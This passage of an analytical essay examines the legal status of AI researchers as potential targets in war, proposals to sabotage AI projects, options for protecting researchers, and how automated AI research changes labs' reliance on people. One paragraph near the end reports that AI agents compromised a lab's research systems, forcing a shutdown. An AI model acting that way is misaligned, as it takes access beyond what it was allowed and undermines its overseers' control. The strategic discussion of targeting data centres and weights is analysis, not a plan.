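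Once a conflict exists, the main rule is distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and never aim at civilians. Frazier notes that the rule binds all states as customary law, and binds by treaty those that joined a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Combatants are mostly members of the armed forces, and the enemy may attack them even when they are asleep or at a desk, so an army engineer who writes targeting software is a lawful target.

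A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities. Frazier quotes the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who says that whether someone is doing so usually has to be decided case by case. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance with a three-part test. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military or to cause death, injury or destruction. It must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other.

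Designing or making weapons normally fails the second part of the test, because soldiers still have to decide to use them. But some of the experts the Red Cross consulted doubted that this should protect a scientist whose knowledge might decide a war, such as the physicists who worked on the first atomic bombs. Anyone who believes that AI will decide the next war could use the same argument against AI researchers.

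The Pentagon's Law of War Manual appears to offer scientists less protection. According to Frazier, it has defined scientists who work for or with the armed forces as combatants. If "with" includes contractors, an enemy that adopted this view could claim a right to kill many civilians at American technology companies.

The legality of an attack also depends on where it takes place. A drone factory is a military objective, so the enemy may bomb it while civilians are working there, as long as the expected civilian deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Under the Red Cross test, those workers are protected again when they go home.

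The director wounded near Yekaterinburg was apparently a civilian travelling by car. If Ukraine carried out the bombing, its lawyers would have to argue that running a drone factory counts as direct participation in hostilities, which is hard to do under the Red Cross test. His driver had even less to do with the fighting. Agents who pretend to be civilians in order to kill may also break a separate rule against treachery.

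AI engineers could lose their civilian protection from attack more easily than people who build drones, because the engineers can keep changing the software after the army receives it. An engineer who adjusts a targeting system for a particular strike is taking part in that strike. One who trained the underlying model a year earlier is much less directly connected to the harm, especially if most customers use the model to write code.

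A researcher at a commercial lab in a country at peace is not a lawful target under any of these rules. War would not automatically change that, even if the army bought the lab's products. Frazier considers the status of AI experts unclear and wants governments to clarify it, so that they can't exploit a loose standard. The status of civilians who work on military projects during a war is indeed unclear, but only a small part of the staff at today's frontier labs do such work.

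### The American ban on assassination

The United States also has a ban on assassination. President Ford issued the first version in 1976 after concerns about abuses by American intelligence agencies, according to *Assassination Ban and E.O. 12333* (Bazan, 2002). The current version, from the Reagan administration, forbids anyone working for the government to take part in assassination. Because the ban is an executive order, a president can change it without asking Congress.

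None of the orders banning assassination defined the term, as the US Army lawyer Parks (1989) noted in *Memorandum of Law*. His memorandum, published in *The Army Lawyer* (1989), became the standard interpretation of the ban. By 1989, the Bush administration was applying the word only to premeditated political murder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Covert Operations That May Kill Foreigners*. The newspaper quoted a government "memorandum of law" that excluded a president's decision to use overt military force from the definition.

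Frazier cites Parks's memorandum for the conclusion that killing civilian scientists in key positions in a vital weapons program would violate the limits on assassination. That reading is reasonable for a secret killing in peacetime but doubtful in war, because the exception for overt force would probably cover an air strike on a weapons laboratory, whoever was working inside.

The ban therefore gives a foreign AI researcher some protection from the CIA in peacetime and much less from the US Air Force in wartime. It does not bind other governments.

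### Sabotaging machines instead of people

The best-known proposal for using force against AI programs mainly targets machines. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power will let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, because whoever had it could dominate everyone else. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

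The paper's summary describes cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs and, at the extreme, physical strikes on data centres. It does not list researchers as targets. It recommends building data centres far from cities, which would reduce deaths from a strike. It mentions scientists in the part about competitiveness, which recommends making it easier for them to immigrate.

A state has practical reasons to target machines rather than researchers. A data centre is large and hard to move, and a lab can't train models without one. Killing researchers is also irreversible, while a state can stop a cyberattack if its rival backs down.

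Deterrence also depends on the rival knowing what will provoke an attack and who will carry it out, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on clear steps of escalation. A rival hit by an unexplained car bomb would not learn what provoked the attack or who was behind it.

But the paper's reasoning could lead a government to attack people as well as machines. It describes leaders who fear for their nation's survival, and mentions that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. If a rival buried its data centres or spread them across dozens of sites, such leaders might decide that its researchers were easier to reach. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in their homes after Iran had put enrichment plants underground.

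### Moral objections

Most AI researchers have done nothing that could justify killing them. They work on commercial products, and any harm from a future system would depend on the decisions of many other people. A weapons designer is more responsible because he or she knows what the product is for. The philosopher Michael Walzer makes a similar distinction in wartime between people who make what soldiers need to fight and people who make what soldiers need to live, such as food. A general-purpose AI model doesn't fit neatly into either category, since an army can use it to plan an attack or to manage its food supply.

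If an AI program were about to cause a catastrophe that endangered many lives, and killing one researcher would stop it, many people would think the killing justified, as some Allied officials did when they considered killing Heisenberg. But the attacker would need to be right that the program was that dangerous, that the researcher was that important to it, and that nothing milder would stop it. The Allies had misjudged both the danger and Heisenberg's importance.

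The second condition is especially hard to meet for AI. In the worked case, removing ten leading researchers delayed a lab by only about four weeks. A delay that short could prevent a catastrophe only if someone used the time to make the system safer or to reach an agreement, and killing the other side's researchers would make an agreement much less likely.

Attacks also harm bystanders, such as the driver near Yekaterinburg. If the researchers agreed to come, the attacker would gain more by hiring them, without killing anyone.

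### The argument from reciprocity

A state that kills a rival's researchers gives the rival a reason to retaliate in kind. If two equal labs each lost ten leading researchers this way, the twenty deaths would delay both labs by about four weeks and give neither an advantage over the other. Any third country with a frontier lab would gain about four weeks on both.

The war in Ukraine suggests that such exchanges are hard to stop. Drone makers on both sides have faced attacks, and the Draganfly executive thought neither side had gained a clear tactical advantage. The reports don't show which side attacked first or whether any attack was retaliation. Russia and Ukraine were already killing each other's soldiers in large numbers, so a few more deaths added little to the risk of escalation. The United States and China are at peace, so the first proven killing of a researcher by either country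 could start a much larger conflict.

The United States has more to lose from an exchange of such attacks than the size of its AI workforce suggests. Its leading labs are mostly in one region, their staff live openly, and a country in the lead has no rival ahead of it to copy while it recovers. China has already restricted some of its researchers' movements, which also makes them harder to attack abroad. But many researchers at American labs are Chinese citizens or have family in China, so a Chinese attack could kill people the Chinese government hopes will return.

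Fear of retaliation does little to restrain a state with no important AI researchers of its own, and even less to restrain a private group. It is also weaker when the attacker expects to stay hidden. When it is unclear who is responsible, a government might blame a rival for an accident and retaliate against people who had nothing to do with it.

### Protecting researchers and what it would cost

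Frazier argues that the United States protects every other input to AI better than it protects the people who develop it. Export controls cover chips, trade-secret law and cybersecurity cover algorithms, and the government guards power plants, but most researchers have no protection beyond what their employers provide. He imagines that after a successful attack on a handful of experts, others would stay away from work, leave the field or move to a country that takes better care of them.

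Frazier's most ambitious option resembles witness protection. The US Marshals Service guards witnesses and their families, moves them to new cities and usually gives them new identities. Few AI researchers would agree to change their names, but some might accept guards or a move to a city with more police. Frazier says the scheme would have to be voluntary because the Constitution limits the government's power over where people live. He also concedes that gathering experts in a few places could make them easier to find.

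Witness protection costs just over $80,000 per person a year. Covering 1,000 researchers at that rate would cost about $80 million a year, less than one of the signing bonuses Meta reportedly offered. The real cost would be higher, since people who keep public jobs and speak at conferences are harder to guard.

The government could instead subsidise labs that improve their own security. This would intrude less on researchers' lives, and Frazier suggests that labs might compete for staff by offering better protection. But it would give public money to some of the richest companies in the world, while staff at small start-ups may need the help more.

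The cheapest option is for labs to share information, such as threatening emails and plans for trips abroad, with the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security. The German case gives this some support. According to Hyatt, warnings from foreign intelligence agencies led to the arrest of one of the suspects before anyone carried out the attack.

Researchers would have to trust the agencies with details of their travel and contacts. Frazier tells the story of Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet geneticist who travelled the world to study crops. The Soviet government had a file on him by 1929 and seized him in 1940, and he never appeared in public again. After the China Initiative, many scientists of Chinese descent in the United States would also hesitate to give the FBI a list of their trips to Beijing.

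A protection program could also become a system of control. China's travel approvals and Iran's guarded homes protect valuable people from foreign agents but also make it harder for them to leave. An American program would need a list of the most important researchers. Foreign spies would want to steal that list, and a future government might use it to restrict the researchers' travel. Frazier recommends public accountability and advice from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. Researchers would be safer still if they could leave the program at any time and have the government delete their records.

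## How automated AI research changes the dependence on people

The delay estimates so far assume that people do nearly all the research. AI systems now do a growing part of it at the largest American labs, which could make a lab either less or more dependent on its researchers.

### How much of the work AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

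Agents were therefore doing about three-quarters of the work, measured in hours. Their share of effective research labour could be quite different. An hour an agent spends watching a training run is worth less than an hour a researcher spends deciding what to train, but an agent may also write in an hour what would take a programmer a day. The agents still needed help from people, who stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

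*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

Other labs mostly publish figures about code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. At Google, AI wrote 25 per cent of new code in October 2024 and 75 per cent about a year and a half later, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Code is easy to count, but writing eight times as much of it doesn't necessarily mean learning eight times as fast. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D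 Automation* that standard tests of AI ability may also fail to reflect how much real research AI has taken over.

AI made 91.3 per cent of Google DeepMind's code changes as of September, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), but only 11.9 per cent of the changes submitted for merging counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88 per cent, people set the direction, corrected the agent several times or rewrote important parts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company credited Argon's unusually high scores to more compute and organisational investment.

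In late November DeepMind's chief nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported. In the article, the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models, which takes much less capability than building them alone. Such help could be important even if the lab's overall pace stayed the same, for example because the remaining problems were getting harder. The two statements also had different purposes. In the safety report, DeepMind had to state whether Argon had reached the company's own danger thresholds for automated research, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card lists them as not reached. The chief was speaking in an interview, which is a chance to impress customers and investors.

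The 88 per cent figure is less useful than it looks to someone trying to slow DeepMind. Most changes needed a person, but many programmers can correct an agent's code. Far fewer may be able to tell that the agent is working on the wrong problem.

### Testing research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure one part of research taste, the design and interpretation of experiments, separately from coding ability. They set eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attacks. The person or model being tested could only describe experiments in words. A separate AI system, the same one in every attempt, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results. Each attempt had 40 hours of chip time.

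Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts tried each problem, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt was compared with that of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On average, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert in the chip time it needed to reach the same score, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

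The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the newest models have mainly become faster at reaching results that an expert could also reach.

The test probably overstates how well the models would compare with people at frontier research. Only three experts on average attempted each problem, and a leading lab's best researcher may well be better than the best of three. The problems also had a clear score that took minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and no expert attempted them without the scoring method, so people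 might have done worse too.

The transcripts show that Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated a run to check its results. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Skipping this step wastes a few hours on a single chip but could waste weeks on a large cluster.

*TasteVal* doesn't measure how well a model chooses problems, and models do worse on tests that come closer to measuring this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human researcher and 50 per cent for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with what researchers in the same fields went on to do. The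 agents often found the directions a field was pursuing but were much worse at turning them into the specific methods researchers chose.

Both tests treat human choices as correct, so a model with better judgement than people would also score badly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, avoided that problem by measuring results. They asked agents to invent a training technique to match one that human researchers had recently developed, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and at best they achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains. This is direct evidence that inventing methods remained much harder for AI in October than improving a known method, although the test covered only one invention.

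### Adding AI to the formula

In the earlier formula, *L* stood for all of a program's effective research labour. Suppose AI now supplies 80 per cent of *L*, and the program loses the people who did 30 per cent of the human share. How much this matters depends on whether AI can take over their work.

If AI and people are perfect substitutes, their contributions add up. *L* falls to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.94, and with equal weights for labour and chips the rate of progress falls by about 3 per cent. If they are strict complements, so that AI work is useless without a matching amount of human work, *L* falls by 30 per cent and the rate of progress by 16 per cent, as it did before automation. The table adds two cases in between, using the elasticity of substitution, and again assumes that replacing the people takes a year.

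| How easily AI replaces people | Fall in *L* | Fall in rate | Lost progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 6% | 3% | 5–6 days |
| Partly (elasticity 0.5) | 8% | 4% | 1 week |
| Hardly (elasticity 0.1) | 18% | 9% | 2 weeks |
| Not at all | 30% | 16% | 4 weeks |

Automation protects the program well against the loss of researchers unless AI can barely replace them. Even if the elasticity of substitution between AI and researchers is 0.5, which economists would call strongly complementary, the program loses a quarter of what it would have lost before automation.

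The table also leaves out the program's quickest response, which is to run more agents. In the first row, 7.5 per cent more AI work would restore *L*, and a lab with spare chips could do that in days. Without spare chips, it would have to take them from experiments or customers. In the last row, more agents would not help at all.

### Why the dependence could fall

A lab keeps a model's skills when a researcher leaves. If a model can do a task well, the lab can run as many copies as its chips allow, each starting with the same skill. Newly promoted researchers need months to become as good as their predecessors, and some never do.

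AI also somewhat reduces labs' reliance on the tacit knowledge that makes people hard to replace. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped the sessions. Fewer researchers also posted requests for help in one of the company's main support channels. Agents apparently now answer many questions that researchers once had to take to the person who built the system, so the lab loses less if that person leaves than it would have a year earlier.

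Work done through AI agents also leaves better records. A researcher who directs agents has to write down what to try, and the system keeps the instructions, code and results. A successor can read these records or ask a model to search them for an experiment that failed two years ago. The records may still omit why the researcher rejected an idea before giving any instructions, which is often the most useful thing to know.

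If AI can design experiments better than most experts, the gap between the best researchers and their colleagues should also narrow. An ordinary researcher using Opus 5.5 may get as much out of a day's chip time as a very good one working alone. But more copies of a model can't supply a skill that no copy has. When the *IdeaTaste* experiments used up to 17 times as many agents, the agents' match with human research levelled off well below the human level.

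### Why it could rise

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limits on progress. Coding and debugging used to take far longer than forming hypotheses. If agents do that work, people spend most of their day forming hypotheses, the part of the job where differences in judgement matter most.

Each person also directs more work. OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher uses at least ten times as much agent computing as the median researcher. Results probably don't rise in proportion to that spending, since some people will spend $7,000 a day badly. A colleague can also take over a departed researcher's agents more easily than their ideas, so losing one heavy user would probably slow a program less than losing ten typical ones.

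A lab might respond to automation by keeping a much smaller research staff. Suppose it needs only 20 people, all equally important, to direct its agents, and ten of them leave, halving the human part of the work. If AI can't replace any of the lost work, the rate falls to 71 per cent of its old level and the program loses about seven weeks, nearly twice as much as when ten stars left a staff of 200. If AI can replace the lost work freely, the program loses about nine days. A smaller staff therefore makes the lab more fragile mainly in the work that AI does badly.

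A lab that automates its research may also have fewer people to promote. Junior researchers have traditionally learned by doing the coding and routine experiments that agents now do. A lab that stops hiring them saves money at first but may have nobody ready to replace its senior staff five years later. German physics departments had a similar problem after their best teachers left in the 1930s, though the effects took years to appear.

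Secrecy could make a company depend on even fewer people. In August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it moved all work with Astra to more secure systems. Such precautions are sensible, but if they also limit who may use the strongest model, fewer people will learn to direct it. A researcher from elsewhere in the company would then need clearance and practice before replacing one of them.

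Labs probably already depend less on most of their researchers, because agents do so much of the work those researchers used to do. They may depend more on the few people who choose their main research directions, but no published data identifies such a group or shows what happened when one of its members left. Most of the lab departures described earlier happened before agents did this much work.

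### The tasks likely to stay human longest

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. That share may understate how much planning the agents do, because OpenAI measured output by the amount of text, and choosing a research direction takes far fewer words than writing code, even when people do it.

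Models improve fastest at tasks with quick, clear results, because developers can give them practice on thousands of examples. But a decision about which approach to build into next year's main model takes months to test and comes up only a few times. Neither people nor models get much practice at it, but experienced people remember earlier decisions and how they turned out.

AI also seems likely to need some years to master predicting an experiment's result before running it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on 1,173 experiments from their study. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a crude guess and the lowest errors that random variation would allow. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90 per cent of that gap by about October 2030. So people who can tell from experience that a costly run will fail still have a valuable skill.

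It is less clear that people will keep an advantage at invention. Neither the 540 submissions by models that Jaffe and Sherburn classified nor the human experts' submissions contained a component that didn't already exist in the literature. Both the experts and the better models mostly combined published methods.

People may keep some tasks because companies or governments want them to. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. These are among the most important decisions in the lab, but the people who make them are poor targets for someone who wants to delay its work, because the authority belongs to the position. A deputy, who may make better or worse decisions, can take over the same day.

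In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, each 1 per cent advance in AI technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. The paper assumes that a lab assigns people and computing power where they add most to research, so staff would move to the remaining human tasks as AI takes over the others. If so, a lab can cover a lost researcher by moving someone from work that AI can finish, unless the remaining tasks need skills that the other staff don't have.

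The period when a few people matter a great deal may be short. OpenAI says it has met its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A year spent replacing a researcher is a large part of that period.

### Whether computing power limits automated research

If chips limit progress, adding AI researchers or losing human ones would not change its speed much. Jaffe and Sherburn cite Davidson and Eth (2025) for the opposite possibility, a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI software fast enough to keep progress accelerating on a fixed number of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that which view is right depends on whether progress requires experiments at the scale of frontier models.

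Suppose automation gives a lab ten times as much effective research labour but no more chips, and labour and chips have equal weight. The lab moves 4.6 times as fast at the paper's higher estimate of the elasticity, 2.58, and 3.2 times as fast in the basic formula. At the estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing, it moves 2.4 times as fast, and even unlimited labour would make it only about five times as fast. If the elasticity is zero and chips were already scarce, the lab doesn't speed up at all.

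Data from inside the labs are inconclusive. OpenAI reports that each researcher who runs experiments ran more of them in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But its computing power also grew a lot over that period, so AI agents may explain only part of the increase. The company expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other limits ease.

*TasteVal* offers some evidence that AI can loosen the limit. Within the test, a model that needs half as much chip time to reach the same result has the same effect as a chip that is twice as fast. Letting a model think longer before each experiment may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more, it became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53 per cent more, though the margin of error includes no improvement. If the gain is real, a lab could use some of its chips to plan experiments and need fewer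 chips to run them.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the chance that better taste alone could keep progress accelerating rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. Their experiments used one chip at a time, whereas a large cluster runs many experiments at once, so the result of one can't inform the others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also separates the chips a lab needs for experiments from those it needs to run AI researchers and to train the next model. Better taste directly reduces only the need for experiment chips.

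A shortage of chips makes good judgement about experiments more valuable. Suppose a research leader's choices make all of a lab's experiments 20 per cent more efficient. Without that person, the lab gets a sixth less out of its chips. The rate of progress then falls by 9 per cent if labour and chips have equal weights, and by 17 per cent if chips alone set the pace, which is slightly more than when ten stars left in the worked case. If chips alone set the pace, losing programmers who only make experiments quicker to write would not slow the lab. The compute bottleneck is therefore a good argument against targeting researchers in general, but a weaker one against targeting those with exceptional judgement. If AI matched their judgement, the argument would apply equally to them.

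### Why a month's delay could cost more

The formula measures lost progress at the program's own speed. If automation makes a program three times as fast, a four-week delay loses progress that would take twelve weeks at today's pace. An equally fast rival would still gain four calendar weeks, but that lead could mean as large a difference between models as a three-month lead does today.

A delay can also grow, because a lab with weaker AI does research more slowly. If the doubling time of three months held for research at frontier labs, a lab whose best model was one month behind would get about 21 per cent less out of its experiments than a rival with a current model. With the old doubling time of 14 months, it would get only 5 per cent less. In the formula, a 21 per cent loss of efficiency slows progress by 11 per cent, so the lab would fall further behind every month until its models caught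 up.

A lab that fell behind its rivals could catch up by using another company's model for its own research. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models that anyone could buy. This option limits the damage to the lab as long as companies keep selling their best models abroad and to competitors. It would help much less if labs kept their strongest research models to themselves.

Faster research might also shorten replacement time. A new employee with a good AI assistant can learn a lab's code in days. But notice periods, visas and pay negotiations take as long as before, and researchers still have to see a few large training runs before they can judge one. If research speeds up threefold and replacement time falls only by half, the lab loses 50 per cent more progress from the same departure than it used to.

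DeepMind found no significant acceleration, which suggests that this effect was still small there in October, but it could grow quickly. The most effective time to delay a program may be shortly before it automates its research, when people still do most of the work and each week lost means one less week of very fast progress later. That gives a fearful government a reason to act early. Its rival would have the same reason, and both could be wrong about how close automation is.

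### From people to chips and model weights

Automated researchers run on chips, so a lab that automates its research needs chips for both experiments and labour. Before automation, losing 10 per cent of its chips slowed the lab in the formula by about 5 per cent. If AI supplies 80 per cent of the lab's labour and that labour shrinks in proportion to the chips, the same loss slows the lab by 9 per cent, while losing 10 per cent of its people slows it by only 1 per cent. An attacker who understood this would focus less on researchers and more on data centres, power supplies and chip exports.

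Copies of one model also share its faults, and a problem with AI agents has stopped more work at once than any researcher's resignation is known to have done. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

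The episode also showed how well a lab can adapt. When OpenAI restricted work with Astra in August, the computing power devoted to this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers used 17 per cent more computing power for other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. If an attacker disabled one model, the lab might move its chips to another within a week, though presumably for less valuable work.

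The other new weak point is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Destroying them would achieve little, because a lab can keep backups. Stealing them would give a rival the lab's AI workforce without the cost of training it. Suppose a rival has the same chips and staff but no AI labour, so its *L* is 0.2 where the lab's is 1. The theft would raise the rival's *L* to 1 and more than double its speed. The lab would continue at its old speed, but its lead would shrink.

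If AI research were automated, foreign intelligence services would still be interested in people, but more for their access than for their skill. An engineer of average ability with permission to copy the weights could matter more to a rival than the lab's most original thinker. The insiders who helped with the Stuxnet attack were valuable for the same reason. Limiting how many employees can reach the weights would reduce this risk, while guarding famous researchers would not.

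### A leader with automated research and a laggard without it

Suppose two programs have equal chips and equally good staff, but only the leader has automated its research, with AI supplying 80 per cent of its labour. The laggard has no AI labour, so it moves at 45 per cent of the leader's speed. After a year, it has made as much progress as the leader made in its first five and a half months, and the gap has grown by more than six and a half months.

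If the leader removed the people who did 30 per cent of the laggard's research, the laggard would lose about 13 days of progress, measured at the leader's speed. The leader would gain almost nothing extra and would give the laggard a reason to retaliate.

The laggard has more to gain from slowing the leader, but removing researchers would hardly help it. Losing 30 per cent of its human work would delay the leader by five or six days if AI could replace those people, and by four weeks if it couldn't. Both delays are small compared with a gap that grows by half a year every year. If AI could replace its researchers, the leader could lose half of them and keep 95 per cent of its speed. Losing half its chips would reduce its speed to 55 per cent, only slightly above the laggard's.

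If chips alone determine how fast research goes, however, the leader's automation gives it no advantage. The two programs move at the same speed, and neither slows much when it loses people, unless they are unusually good at choosing experiments.

A laggard would do better to hire from the leader. Someone who knows how the leader organised its agents, and which automation attempts failed, could help the laggard automate sooner. If that person brought automation forward by one month, the laggard would gain about 17 days of progress at the leader's speed. That is three times as much as the leader would lose if everyone in the 30 per cent example left and AI replaced them.
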